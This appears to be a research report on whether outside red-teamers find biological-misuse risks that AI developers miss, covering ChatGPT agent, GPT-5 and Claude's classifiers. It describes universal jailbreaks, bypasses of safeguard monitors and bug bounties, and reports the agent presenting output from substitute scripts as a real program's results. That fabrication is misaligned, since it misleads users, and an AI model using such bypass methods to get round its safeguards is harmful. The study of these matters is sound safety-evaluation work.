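# External red-teaming of frontier AI models for biological risk: do outside experts find what internal teams miss?

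## What outside testers do, and what would count as finding something the developer missed

In external red-teaming, people outside an AI company probe its models for dangerous behaviour. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems ("frontier models"), do most of their safety testing with their own staff. They report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. They also bring in outside testers, including biologists, AI security specialists, nonprofit groups and government institutes. Strictly speaking, red-teaming means open-ended, adversarial probing by people, but outside testers also run fixed sets of scored questions.

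Help with biological weapons is one of the main things outside testers look for. The case for using them rests partly on the idea that a company's own team has blind spots, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against these as one reason for external testing. One can check this idea case by case by asking whether the outside experts found anything the internal team missed.

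### Why developers test for biological misuse

Laboratory biology is a small part of what people use frontier models for, but every safety framework that a frontier developer had released by September 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic gives two reasons for its own concern. First, a virus could spread far beyond its initial target, unlike a more local weapon. Second, some of the material obstacles have shrunk, since synthetic DNA, reagent kits and standard laboratory machines have become cheaper or easier to get. Know-how is therefore a larger share of the remaining difficulty, and a model, unlike a website, can respond when a person gets stuck. Anthropic considers the whole scenario low probability but high impact.

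Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its model. The model often produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge in some areas, but seldom in most. Anthropic judged that the help to a bad actor was probably small at that time but growing fast, and that real risk might be two or three years away. That forecast was about right by the company's own standard. When it released Claude Opus 4 two years later, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education towards a biological weapon.

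### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, which refusals would hide, so the tester needs a version with reduced protections. Developers therefore make helpful-only models, which lack trained refusals and comply with any request. They may also switch off the classifiers, separate systems that scan requests and answers and block any they flag as dangerous. A safeguard test measures whether the protections keep harmful help from users, so the tester needs all of them running, as in the finished product.

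A single score can mix a model's ability to answer questions with its tendency to refuse them. In a comparison by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on human pathogens. It did very well on the few it answered, but those aren't enough to show how it would have done on the whole test. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out the refused questions, and flags the models that refused a large share.

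Outsiders can contribute different things to each kind of test. In capability tests, the developer can run most of the published question sets itself, more often and on more versions of the model than an outsider can, and an outside run of the same questions will usually produce a similar score. Outsiders can add judgement. A virologist with long laboratory experience may see that a fluent answer would fail in practice, or that a dull-looking one contains the difficult part of the work.

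The search for flaws in safeguards has no natural end, because even a thousand failed attempts by the internal team do not show that no universal jailbreak exists. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets a model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden requests. More people, attacking in different ways, will tend to find more of them. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to develop internal red-teaming until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in the company's bug bounties combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report). Listing this as a goal suggests that Anthropic is not sure it has reached it.

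### Who the outside testers are

Some outside testers are contractors who work inside the developer's own process, such as Signature Science and Gryphon Scientific, now part of Deloitte. The developer agrees a task with the firm and reports the outcome in its own documents. In Anthropic's 2023 project, for example, the experts first helped to define which information is dangerous, how separate pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how accurate a model would have to be. They then worked with the model while Anthropic developed quantitative tests of its capabilities. The stated aim was to turn expert knowledge into automated tests that anyone at the company could repeat. To the extent that this succeeds, the internal team's next result already draws on the outsiders' knowledge.

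Independent bodies choose more of their own methods. SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes biology tests and runs them on models from many companies. Its public dashboard covers nine developers and more than three years. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, specialises in AI security rather than biology. Their independence is partial, since OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and approves what they publish from their assessments.

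The third group is government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested Anthropic's models before release under voluntary arrangements, and both also work with OpenAI. Anthropic says governments have special knowledge of what hostile groups plan and intend. A government tester may therefore judge an answer more or less dangerous than the internal team did, and be unable to explain why in public.

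OpenAI sorts outside work by activity instead. Besides independent evaluations, it lists "methodology review" and "subject-matter expert probing". In a methodology review, outsiders criticise the developer's way of testing and need not test the model themselves. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks and rate the model's help. OpenAI reserves the term red-teaming for attempts to break safeguards. The distinction is useful because a biologist who rates a helpful-only model does not learn whether the public product would have refused.

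### The tests that recur

System cards and outside reports repeatedly use the same few question sets, most of them written by SecureBio. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 questions on practical virology, many with images, and focuses on working out why an experiment has gone wrong. It covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material. SecureBio modelled two text-only tests on it. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that an expert panel identified as especially worrying for misuse. World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes a free-text answer, and a grader checks it against a list of things it must and must not contain.

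Scores on these tests need careful interpretation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer's account of its own model, lists 279 VCT questions rather than 322, perhaps because the set has changed. It excludes the 172 that need images, so its result covers only 107 questions and can't be compared with a score on the full test. The human baseline is also uneven, because experts often answer only a subset of the questions, usually within their own speciality. A model that outscores them has therefore beaten specialists in their own fields, though they answered fewer questions than the model did.

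In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) also described many biology tests as close to saturated, with models scoring above the human experts. Cai pointed out that the VCT covers only a single question and answer, whereas a person who wanted help would ask follow-up questions. SecureBio tests longer work with ABC-Bench, in which a model carries out biology tasks with software tools, and ABLE, which measures how well a model uses specialised biological AI programs. None of these tests shows what a person could achieve in the lab with a model's help. Measuring that uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with other resources such as the internet, takes trials with people.

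*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a different sort of test because it measures refusals. It has 542 prompts, all handwritten by specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks. Of those, 249 concern information with catastrophic potential and 149 concern research that verified scientists might properly ask about. The other 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately close to the line, and a model should answer them. Without these harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

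SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 models, while every model answered at least 75% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio gives the models the prompts directly and lists resistance to jailbreaks as future work. A high BioTIER score is therefore evidence of how a model responds when someone simply asks, but only weak evidence of how it would respond to a determined attacker.

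### The thresholds that give a result its consequences

A test result matters most to a developer when it bears on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for biology. A model reaches High if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified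 safeguards that would be adequate. These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic similarly separates known weapons from new ones, with thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological"). A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In the policy's July 2026 wording, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

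Anthropic revised the second definition, its CB-2 threshold for new weapons, on May 26, 2026, according to its version history. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older text referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be, but the new standard of substituting for a world-leading specialist sounds higher than assisting a team that already has experts. A CB-2 verdict from April 2026 is therefore based on different wording from one made in June 2026.

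None of these definitions includes a test score, so an outsider and a developer can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. They may also use different baselines. A biologist who calls a model no better than an internet search is thinking of today's internet, including AI-written summaries, while the baseline for OpenAI's High threshold is what people had in 2021. A model could meet that threshold and still seem unremarkable to the biologist.

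### Four outcomes

Once an outside tester has reported and the developer has published its own account, one can sort what happened into four outcomes. A single engagement may produce more than one, such as one on capability and another on safeguards.

A new finding is a capability or flaw that an outside tester reports and the internal team did not already know about. The best evidence of this is a statement from the developer that it did not know. If the developer makes a change after the report, such as retraining a classifier or delaying a release, that is good evidence that the finding mattered but weaker evidence that it was new, because the developer may already have been working on a fix.

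An outside tester confirms the developer's conclusion by reaching it separately. The more independent the methods, the stronger the confirmation. If the internal team and the outsider both ran the VCT, the second run mostly rules out a mistake in the first. It is stronger evidence if an experienced virologist spent days in free conversation with the model and reached the same conclusion that the question sets supported.

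Two conclusions contradict each other only if they cannot both be true of the same model in the same condition. Apparent contradictions are common, and many will turn out not to be real. The outside tester may have had an earlier checkpoint (a version saved part-way through training), or protections may have changed between the two tests. During the roughly three months in which Marshall and colleagues were finishing their paper, the refusals of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, and those of two other developers' models fell. If one tester had measured the same product at the start of that period and another at the end, they would have disagreed without either being wrong.

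"No finding" means that the outsider tested and reported nothing that adds to, supports or disputes the developer's account. It is easy to mistake for confirmation. If a tester spends a few days trying to break a safeguard and fails, the safeguard may be strong, or the tester may have lacked enough time or the right access. The failure supports the developer's claim only if the effort was large enough that it would probably have exposed a serious flaw.

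### Why a list of outside findings cannot settle the question

Suppose outside testers report ten flaws in a model's safeguards. Whether that reflects badly on the internal team depends on how many of the ten the team had already found and how many other flaws it had found that the outsiders missed.

Wildlife researchers long ago solved a version of this problem, estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch are marked, the lake holds many more fish than anyone has caught. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recounts how software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied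 the case of exactly two inspectors, the closest match to one internal team and one outside group.

The reasoning takes one step. Treat the outsiders' findings as a fair sample of all the flaws there are. The share of that sample which the internal team had already found is then an estimate of the share of all flaws that it had found. Rearranged, this gives the formula that *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies to software faults, which biologists know as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

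estimated total = (internal flaws × external flaws) ÷ flaws that both found

Take invented numbers. The internal team has found 20 flaws and the outsiders 10.

| | Both found 4 | Both found 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws only the outsiders found | 6 | 2 |
| Different flaws found in all | 26 | 22 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 25 |
| Estimated still unfound | 24 | 3 |

In each column, the outside testers found ten flaws. In the first, the internal team had already found four of those ten (40%), and about as many flaws remain undiscovered as the two teams have found together. In the second, the internal team had already found eight (80%), and the two teams together have found nearly all the flaws.

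Even a list of only the new findings doesn't show what share of the flaws the internal team missed. Suppose the internal team finds 60 flaws and the outsiders find 30, with 24 in common. The outsiders again have six new findings, as in the first column, but the estimated total is 75 flaws and only nine remain unfound. Six new findings can come from an internal team that misses most flaws or from one that misses a fifth of them.

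The formula depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in AI testing. One is that the two searches are independent, so that outsiders are no more and no less likely to find a flaw because the internal team found it. A developer that steers outsiders towards its own concerns increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If it asks them to skip known problems, or fixes those problems before testing starts, the overlap falls and the estimate becomes too high. Specialisation has the same effect, because biologists and AI security specialists may share few findings if they look in different places.

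Flaws must also be equally easy to find, and they never are. Imagine 50 flaws, of which ten are obvious and both teams find all ten. Of the 40 hard ones the internal team finds ten, the outsiders find four, and one is common to both. The internal total is 20, the external total 14 and the overlap 11, which gives an estimate of about 25, half the true number. The obvious flaws have made the search look thorough. (The teams need not be equally skilled; the simple formula allows for that.)

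More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow for flaws that differ in difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four models, which differ in whether they treat faults as equally easy to find and searchers as equally able. But these models need more searchers than most AI tests have. An internal team and one outside group count as two, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the models substantially underestimate the number of faults.

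Jailbreaks are harder to count than faults in a software document. A fault is fairly definite, but one jailbreak may have dozens of variants, and a universal jailbreak matters more than any number of single prompts that slipped through. Nobody should expect a trustworthy total from the published record on AI models. The formula is still useful because it shows that the most important missing fact is what the internal team already had on its list the day the outside testers began.

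## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: biologists and AI security specialists test the same system

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It could search the web, operate a browser, run code and draw on a user's own files. It belonged to the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review of the launch, points out that OpenAI had until then called its models safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but was now relying on safeguards.

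OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes capability and safeguard tests by outsiders, including biologists, AI security specialists and two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. This makes the release useful for comparing what biologists and security specialists can find.

### OpenAI's own capability results

OpenAI ran four sets of biology questions itself.

| Test | Source of the questions | ChatGPT agent's result | Human comparison |
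|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | Above 20% in each of five stages of making a threat | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | SecureBio | No higher than earlier OpenAI models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Protocol troubleshooting (108 questions) | Adapted from a set by FutureHouse, a research organisation | Highest of the OpenAI models compared | Below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) |
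| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | Some gain from web browsing | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) |

For the protocol test, OpenAI put serious errors into published laboratory procedures, described the failed experiment that resulted, and asked for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the test to provide a human baseline. The tacit-knowledge questions cover what people learn at the bench or from colleagues in the field.

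ChatGPT agent beat most individual experts on tacit knowledge, fell short of a typical expert on protocols, and made no progress on virology. Browsing makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer to a test question online has not shown that it can work the answer out. OpenAI treats such cases as contamination. After a stricter clean-up of the protocol test, o3 scored lower than the 43% that OpenAI had published for it a few months earlier.

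Outsiders wrote, or helped to write, all four sets. Their knowledge was already in OpenAI's results before any outside tester opened the model.

OpenAI switched on the High safeguards even though it concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model across without any one of them looking decisive. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same account in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). A month earlier, the company had written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High, so nobody outside had to persuade it that the threshold was near.

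How the scores led to the decision is less clear. On the VCT, SecureBio's virology test, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Yet OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* objects that the company never explained why. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, was written because many developers publish test results without enough detail on how those results shaped their judgment of risk. Outside testers have no agreed way to convert scores into estimates of risk either. In *2025 in Review* (2026), SecureBio's leaders, Mueller and Donoughe, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

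### SecureBio: a small number of well-chosen questions

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. Because they entered questions by hand, they could use only a few, which they chose to find out whether the agent could answer anything that o3 could not. "Hard" questions were those that o3 got right in at most three of ten attempts, and control questions were those it always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

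The external test used 15 hard questions and ten controls from the Virology Capabilities Test. The agent answered the controls and failed the hard questions, much as o3 had. This supports OpenAI's own finding of no progress in virology, but only weakly, because SecureBio had written the questions for both tests.

The result was different on World-Class Biology, the set on rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio selected ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, for example because only one publication contains the answer. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

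That is a small sample. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still have scored four or more about one time in twenty. The questions were also chosen because o3 fails them, which favours the agent a little. Some of those failures will be peculiar to o3, so a different model of equal skill should do better on them. But SecureBio chose the hard VCT questions in the same way, and the agent showed no gain on those. The obvious difference is that the World-Class Biology questions required a literature search. That supports SecureBio's conclusion that the agent performed at roughly o3's level but did better on tasks that benefit from finding and comparing many sources.

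SecureBio saw this ability as the agent's main advance and thought it gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. OpenAI had tried to keep answers found online out of its scores because it wanted to test how well the model reasons, and looking up answers made the test less valid. But a person planning harm would not care whether the model had worked out an answer or looked it up.

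A change to the product spoiled another part of SecureBio's testing. SecureBio had chosen five hard and five control questions from each of two further tests, on human pathogens and on molecular biology. While it was running them, the agent stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code, and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on these 20 questions fell below o3's. The testers noticed the change because they were watching the chat window. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agent was worse than its predecessor at pathogen work. Outsiders who test through a live product depend on the developer to keep it unchanged, or at least to announce changes. SecureBio now discloses which configurations of a model it had access to for each evaluation.

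The agent's results on longer tasks were uneven. It designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly in nearly every run. It partly succeeded on a computer-based exercise about obtaining a pathogen, and got past an error where earlier models had tended to fail. When SecureBio asked it to generate protein sequences with a specialised design program, it could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. A specialist would probably catch the deception, but a novice might waste a lot of time on it.

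### What the virologists noticed

Two of SecureBio's testers were virologists with doctorates and six and ten years of laboratory work with highly pathogenic human viruses. They spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They noticed that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

They also found that they could "stack" tasks by combining background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help in one complex request, which the agent would handle in a single interaction. The virologists judged that this gave a clearer path to potential harm.

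Question sets are bad at detecting this kind of improvement because each answer is graded separately. Two models that answer the same five questions correctly get the same score, even if only one can combine the answers into a coherent plan. For a user without laboratory experience, combining them may well be the hardest part. SecureBio's red-teaming also indicated that the agent was more accurate than o3 at identifying which approaches would do the most harm for the least effort. Most question sets don't test this either, because each question already specifies the approach.

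These are impressions from two people over about ten hours, without a control group. They also used a helpful-only model, so their work doesn't show what the released product would refuse. Still, they identified something specific that OpenAI could test and that none of its four question sets had detected.

### Signature Science and the seven experts

OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science to examine the more extreme possibility that the model could help create a new threat, which would bear on the Critical threshold. The experts designed their own scenarios, worked with the model before OpenAI had added its protections, and rated each exchange against the company's risk thresholds. They rated none as Critical. The model could summarise and combine published work on modifying pathogens, but they did not find that it helped significantly more than existing resources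 in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

Signature Science supplied the main evidence that the model fell short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI published no test of its own on this question, so Signature Science was not checking an internal result. Its evidence is hard to weigh because OpenAI does not say how many experts took part, how many scenarios they tried or how long they spent.

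The finding is consistent with remarks by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a review of the launch. Barak wrote that in 2024 models might have offered only what a search could find, but that this was "definitely not true today", and that the risk was very real according to OpenAI's evaluations "and those of our experts". Signature Science looked at new threats and compared the model with existing resources, whereas Barak was writing about biological risk in general, most of which concerns known pathogens. His remark is more interesting as evidence that the outside experts' opinions counted in OpenAI's decision.

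Seven other experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and then filled in a survey. OpenAI reports an average success rate of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The experts rated the agent close to specialist level at finding protocol information, troubleshooting and answering biology questions. It did worse when it had to act, for instance by operating a biological design program, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete responses.

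The 7.7 figure is of limited use because it covers only the tasks the experts attempted, and OpenAI gives no matching score for o3 or a search engine. The experts' comments on who would benefit are more informative. They expected the largest gains for graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills. The agent also gave some incorrect details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts considered a resourceful, persistent novice the real threat.

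OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so the experts' verdict supported roughly the same conclusion as the company's own tests, that there was cause for concern but no proof. This confirmation is fairly valuable because the experts did not rely on the question sets. SecureBio's observations about searching and stacking are the best candidates for a new finding on capability. OpenAI had built the agent to carry out multi-step research and must have known in general that it was good at it, but the company does not say whether its staff had seen what this meant for a would-be attacker.

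### Sixteen biologists try to get past the safeguards

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers about work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, the monitor, which determined whether the user could see the response. OpenAI also scanned conversations for misuse and could ban the users responsible.

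OpenAI recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers, to attack these layers. All had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had done biological red-teaming for the company before. They used a pre-release version of the ordinary web product, with early versions of the classifier and monitor running. Each picked a scoring guide that represented one route to a weapon and tried to score as high as possible.

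The red-teamers made 179 submissions. In 110, the red-teamer believed the conversations, taken together, were unsafe. In the other 69, the red-teamer thought the responses were safe but wanted OpenAI to look at them, in 25 cases because the model had refused a harmless request. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed.

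The number of real failures in the safeguards could be much lower than 16, because OpenAI does not say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it judged acceptable. OpenAI and the biologists also disagreed widely about what was unsafe. Of the 110 submissions that the biologists thought unsafe, OpenAI scored at least 94 below its thresholds. The biologists may have been too cautious, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments, because experts themselves lack a full consensus on such research. It believes that it errs on the side of refusing too much. The 25 complaints about unnecessary refusals give that some support, but the 94 submissions are evidence against it.

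OpenAI also turned some of the red-teamers' prompts into a test of the model's training without the classifier or monitor. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The other layers had to handle the remaining 12%. The monitor caught 83.8% of the responses it should have caught on a separate set of difficult examples, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

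### FAR.AI and the government institutes

FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system over two weeks and identified three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defence. It also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which FAR.AI saw as a potential single point of failure. But it considered this approach more robust than checking only the final answer, because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. Overall, FAR.AI judged that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

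UK AISI had much better access. As part of a longer collaboration, OpenAI let it read the monitor's reasoning and the policy text the monitor applied, neither of which an ordinary attacker could see. UK AISI began by testing o3 with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks, all of which later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system for further testing.

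The seven attacks were probably new to OpenAI, and they are probably the most important finding in the system card. OpenAI does not say that it was unaware of them, but it calls the institute's investigations "thorough and instructive" and credits them with helping it fix the vulnerabilities, which suggests that it had not already found them. The attacks also affected the protection that mattered most. OpenAI argues that causing serious harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, and an attacker could use a universal jailbreak throughout that time.

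CAISI also had early access, but OpenAI reports no results from CAISI's work on the biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two "novel" security vulnerabilities, unrelated to biology, that CAISI found in the agent. They could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate that user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and its team needed knowledge of both conventional software security and AI agents to see that they were exploitable. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is a clear case of outsiders finding something that OpenAI's staff had missed.

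### An hour with the agent

OpenAI also tested the product, with its safeguards in place, on people with no biological training. It hired contractors with backgrounds in other sciences and engineering, gave them at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, and set them two 60-minute quizzes. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing a particular dangerous biological agent. Participants took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and the other with search engines and other ordinary resources. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were.

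The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that the agent had no such effect. Its tests of whether the benefit exceeded that size support this conclusion. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, close enough to 1 to be evidence of a smaller benefit or none.

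The agent may still provide a moderate benefit. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's published margins, its effect on first-quiz scores could be anywhere from a three-point drop to a 15-point gain. Because the safeguards were on, the result is also weak evidence of what the model could have done without them.

The one-hour time limit is a bigger weakness, because OpenAI's own threat model assumes weeks or months, and the seven experts had been most worried about a novice who persists. OpenAI cites the study as evidence that people could not gather dangerous information bit by bit over many innocent-looking requests. The study is fair evidence about a casual user but provides little evidence about a persistent novice.

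### What each kind of expert contributed

OpenAI considers both groups necessary because most expert red-teamers cannot judge how harmful a biological answer is, and most biologists have no experience exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI says it pairs them for its most sophisticated red-teaming, but it gives no separate result for paired teams on ChatGPT agent.

The biologists began contributing before anyone tested the product. During the work on OpenAI's threat model, experts identified a worrying scenario that the High threshold leaves out, in which the model helps people who are already experts to create, modify and deploy known threats. Even a skilled security specialist would have had little reason to suggest this scenario. OpenAI added protections against it before launch. In the tests, biologists noticed the value of stacked tasks, found errors that would set a user back months,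 and identified harmless requests that the model should have answered.

The security specialists found reusable methods and structural weaknesses without having to decide what counts as dangerous biology, because OpenAI gave the government testers specific queries to use. That saves time, but it makes the seriousness of a successful attack depend on which queries were chosen. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly cautions that, in the institute's own measurements, a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Someone who knows biology still has to read the answers to judge the risk.

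UK AISI's security specialists found seven universal attacks, while OpenAI attributes none to the 16 biologists, even though their campaign was also looking for universal jailbreaks. Time and access may explain as much of this gap as training does. UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, had started work in May and got several attempts as OpenAI made repairs, while the biologists had the web product. FAR.AI also had security expertise, but in 40 hours it found only partial weaknesses.

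According to OpenAI, UK AISI's team also combined people who knew AI red-teaming with people who knew biosecurity. The most productive outside group was therefore a mixed one. This is consistent with OpenAI's reasons for pairing its testers, but one team with privileged access can't prove that mixing expertise works better.

### How hard is the next attack to find?

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* raises an objection to all of these safeguard results. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that red-teamers found, so it is now unclear how hard it would be to find another. The seven patched attacks don't show whether the system had seven serious flaws or seventy. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, the biosecurity consultant Nikki Teran was much more positive about the release and praised OpenAI's caution and its use of outside red-teamers, but still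 listed the system's robustness to jailbreaks among the open questions.

OpenAI does not say whether FAR.AI and UK AISI found any of the same flaws. In principle, the capture-recapture method could have used that overlap to give a rough estimate of how many flaws both had missed.

OpenAI accepts that people may discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. It considers the risk small enough because such jailbreaks will be hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and it expects to learn of public ones quickly and fix them, partly through its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which it opened on launch day. The critical review doubts that bans will work, because an offender can use several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this. In one check, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human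 review, and staff banned the accounts. OpenAI does not report a trial in which the red-teamers tried to avoid detection or came back under new names.

A better reply came in September, when OpenAI published UK AISI's view of their joint work. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. This addresses the objection directly because it describes the effort needed for the next attack rather than the number of past ones. However, it is a qualitative judgment reported by the company being tested, and it covers a period that extended to the release of GPT-5 in August.

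FAR.AI found only partial weaknesses in ChatGPT agent but had more success with GPT-5, which was released a few weeks later. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), the group reports that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's, but that FAR.AI bypassed all of the real-time ones before release, a vulnerability that OpenAI then mitigated. FAR.AI may have had more time or different access when it tested GPT-5. Either way, its 40 hours on ChatGPT agent can't have been enough to show that no complete bypass existed.

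Answering the objection properly requires measuring how much effort an attack takes. UK AISI has since done this for two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal attack for biological misuse on the later system. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four newer models from different developers and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. It found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. For the weakest of the four models, $58 was enough. These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI expects that a skilled one could find many more ways past the safeguards.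 OpenAI published no comparable estimate for ChatGPT agent, in hours or in dollars.

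## Claude's classifiers and GPT-5, 2025: what government testers found

On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of its work with government testers. UK AISI and CAISI had attacked the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and UK AISI had attacked GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic had already released the results of two large tests of its own, so readers can compare what it believed with what the institutes found.

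### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained to recognise dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden, and a model uses it to generate example requests and answers for training the classifiers. One classifier checks each user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

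To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it was rated at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's answer. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (about 3,200 to 7,400, allowing for error). None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered.

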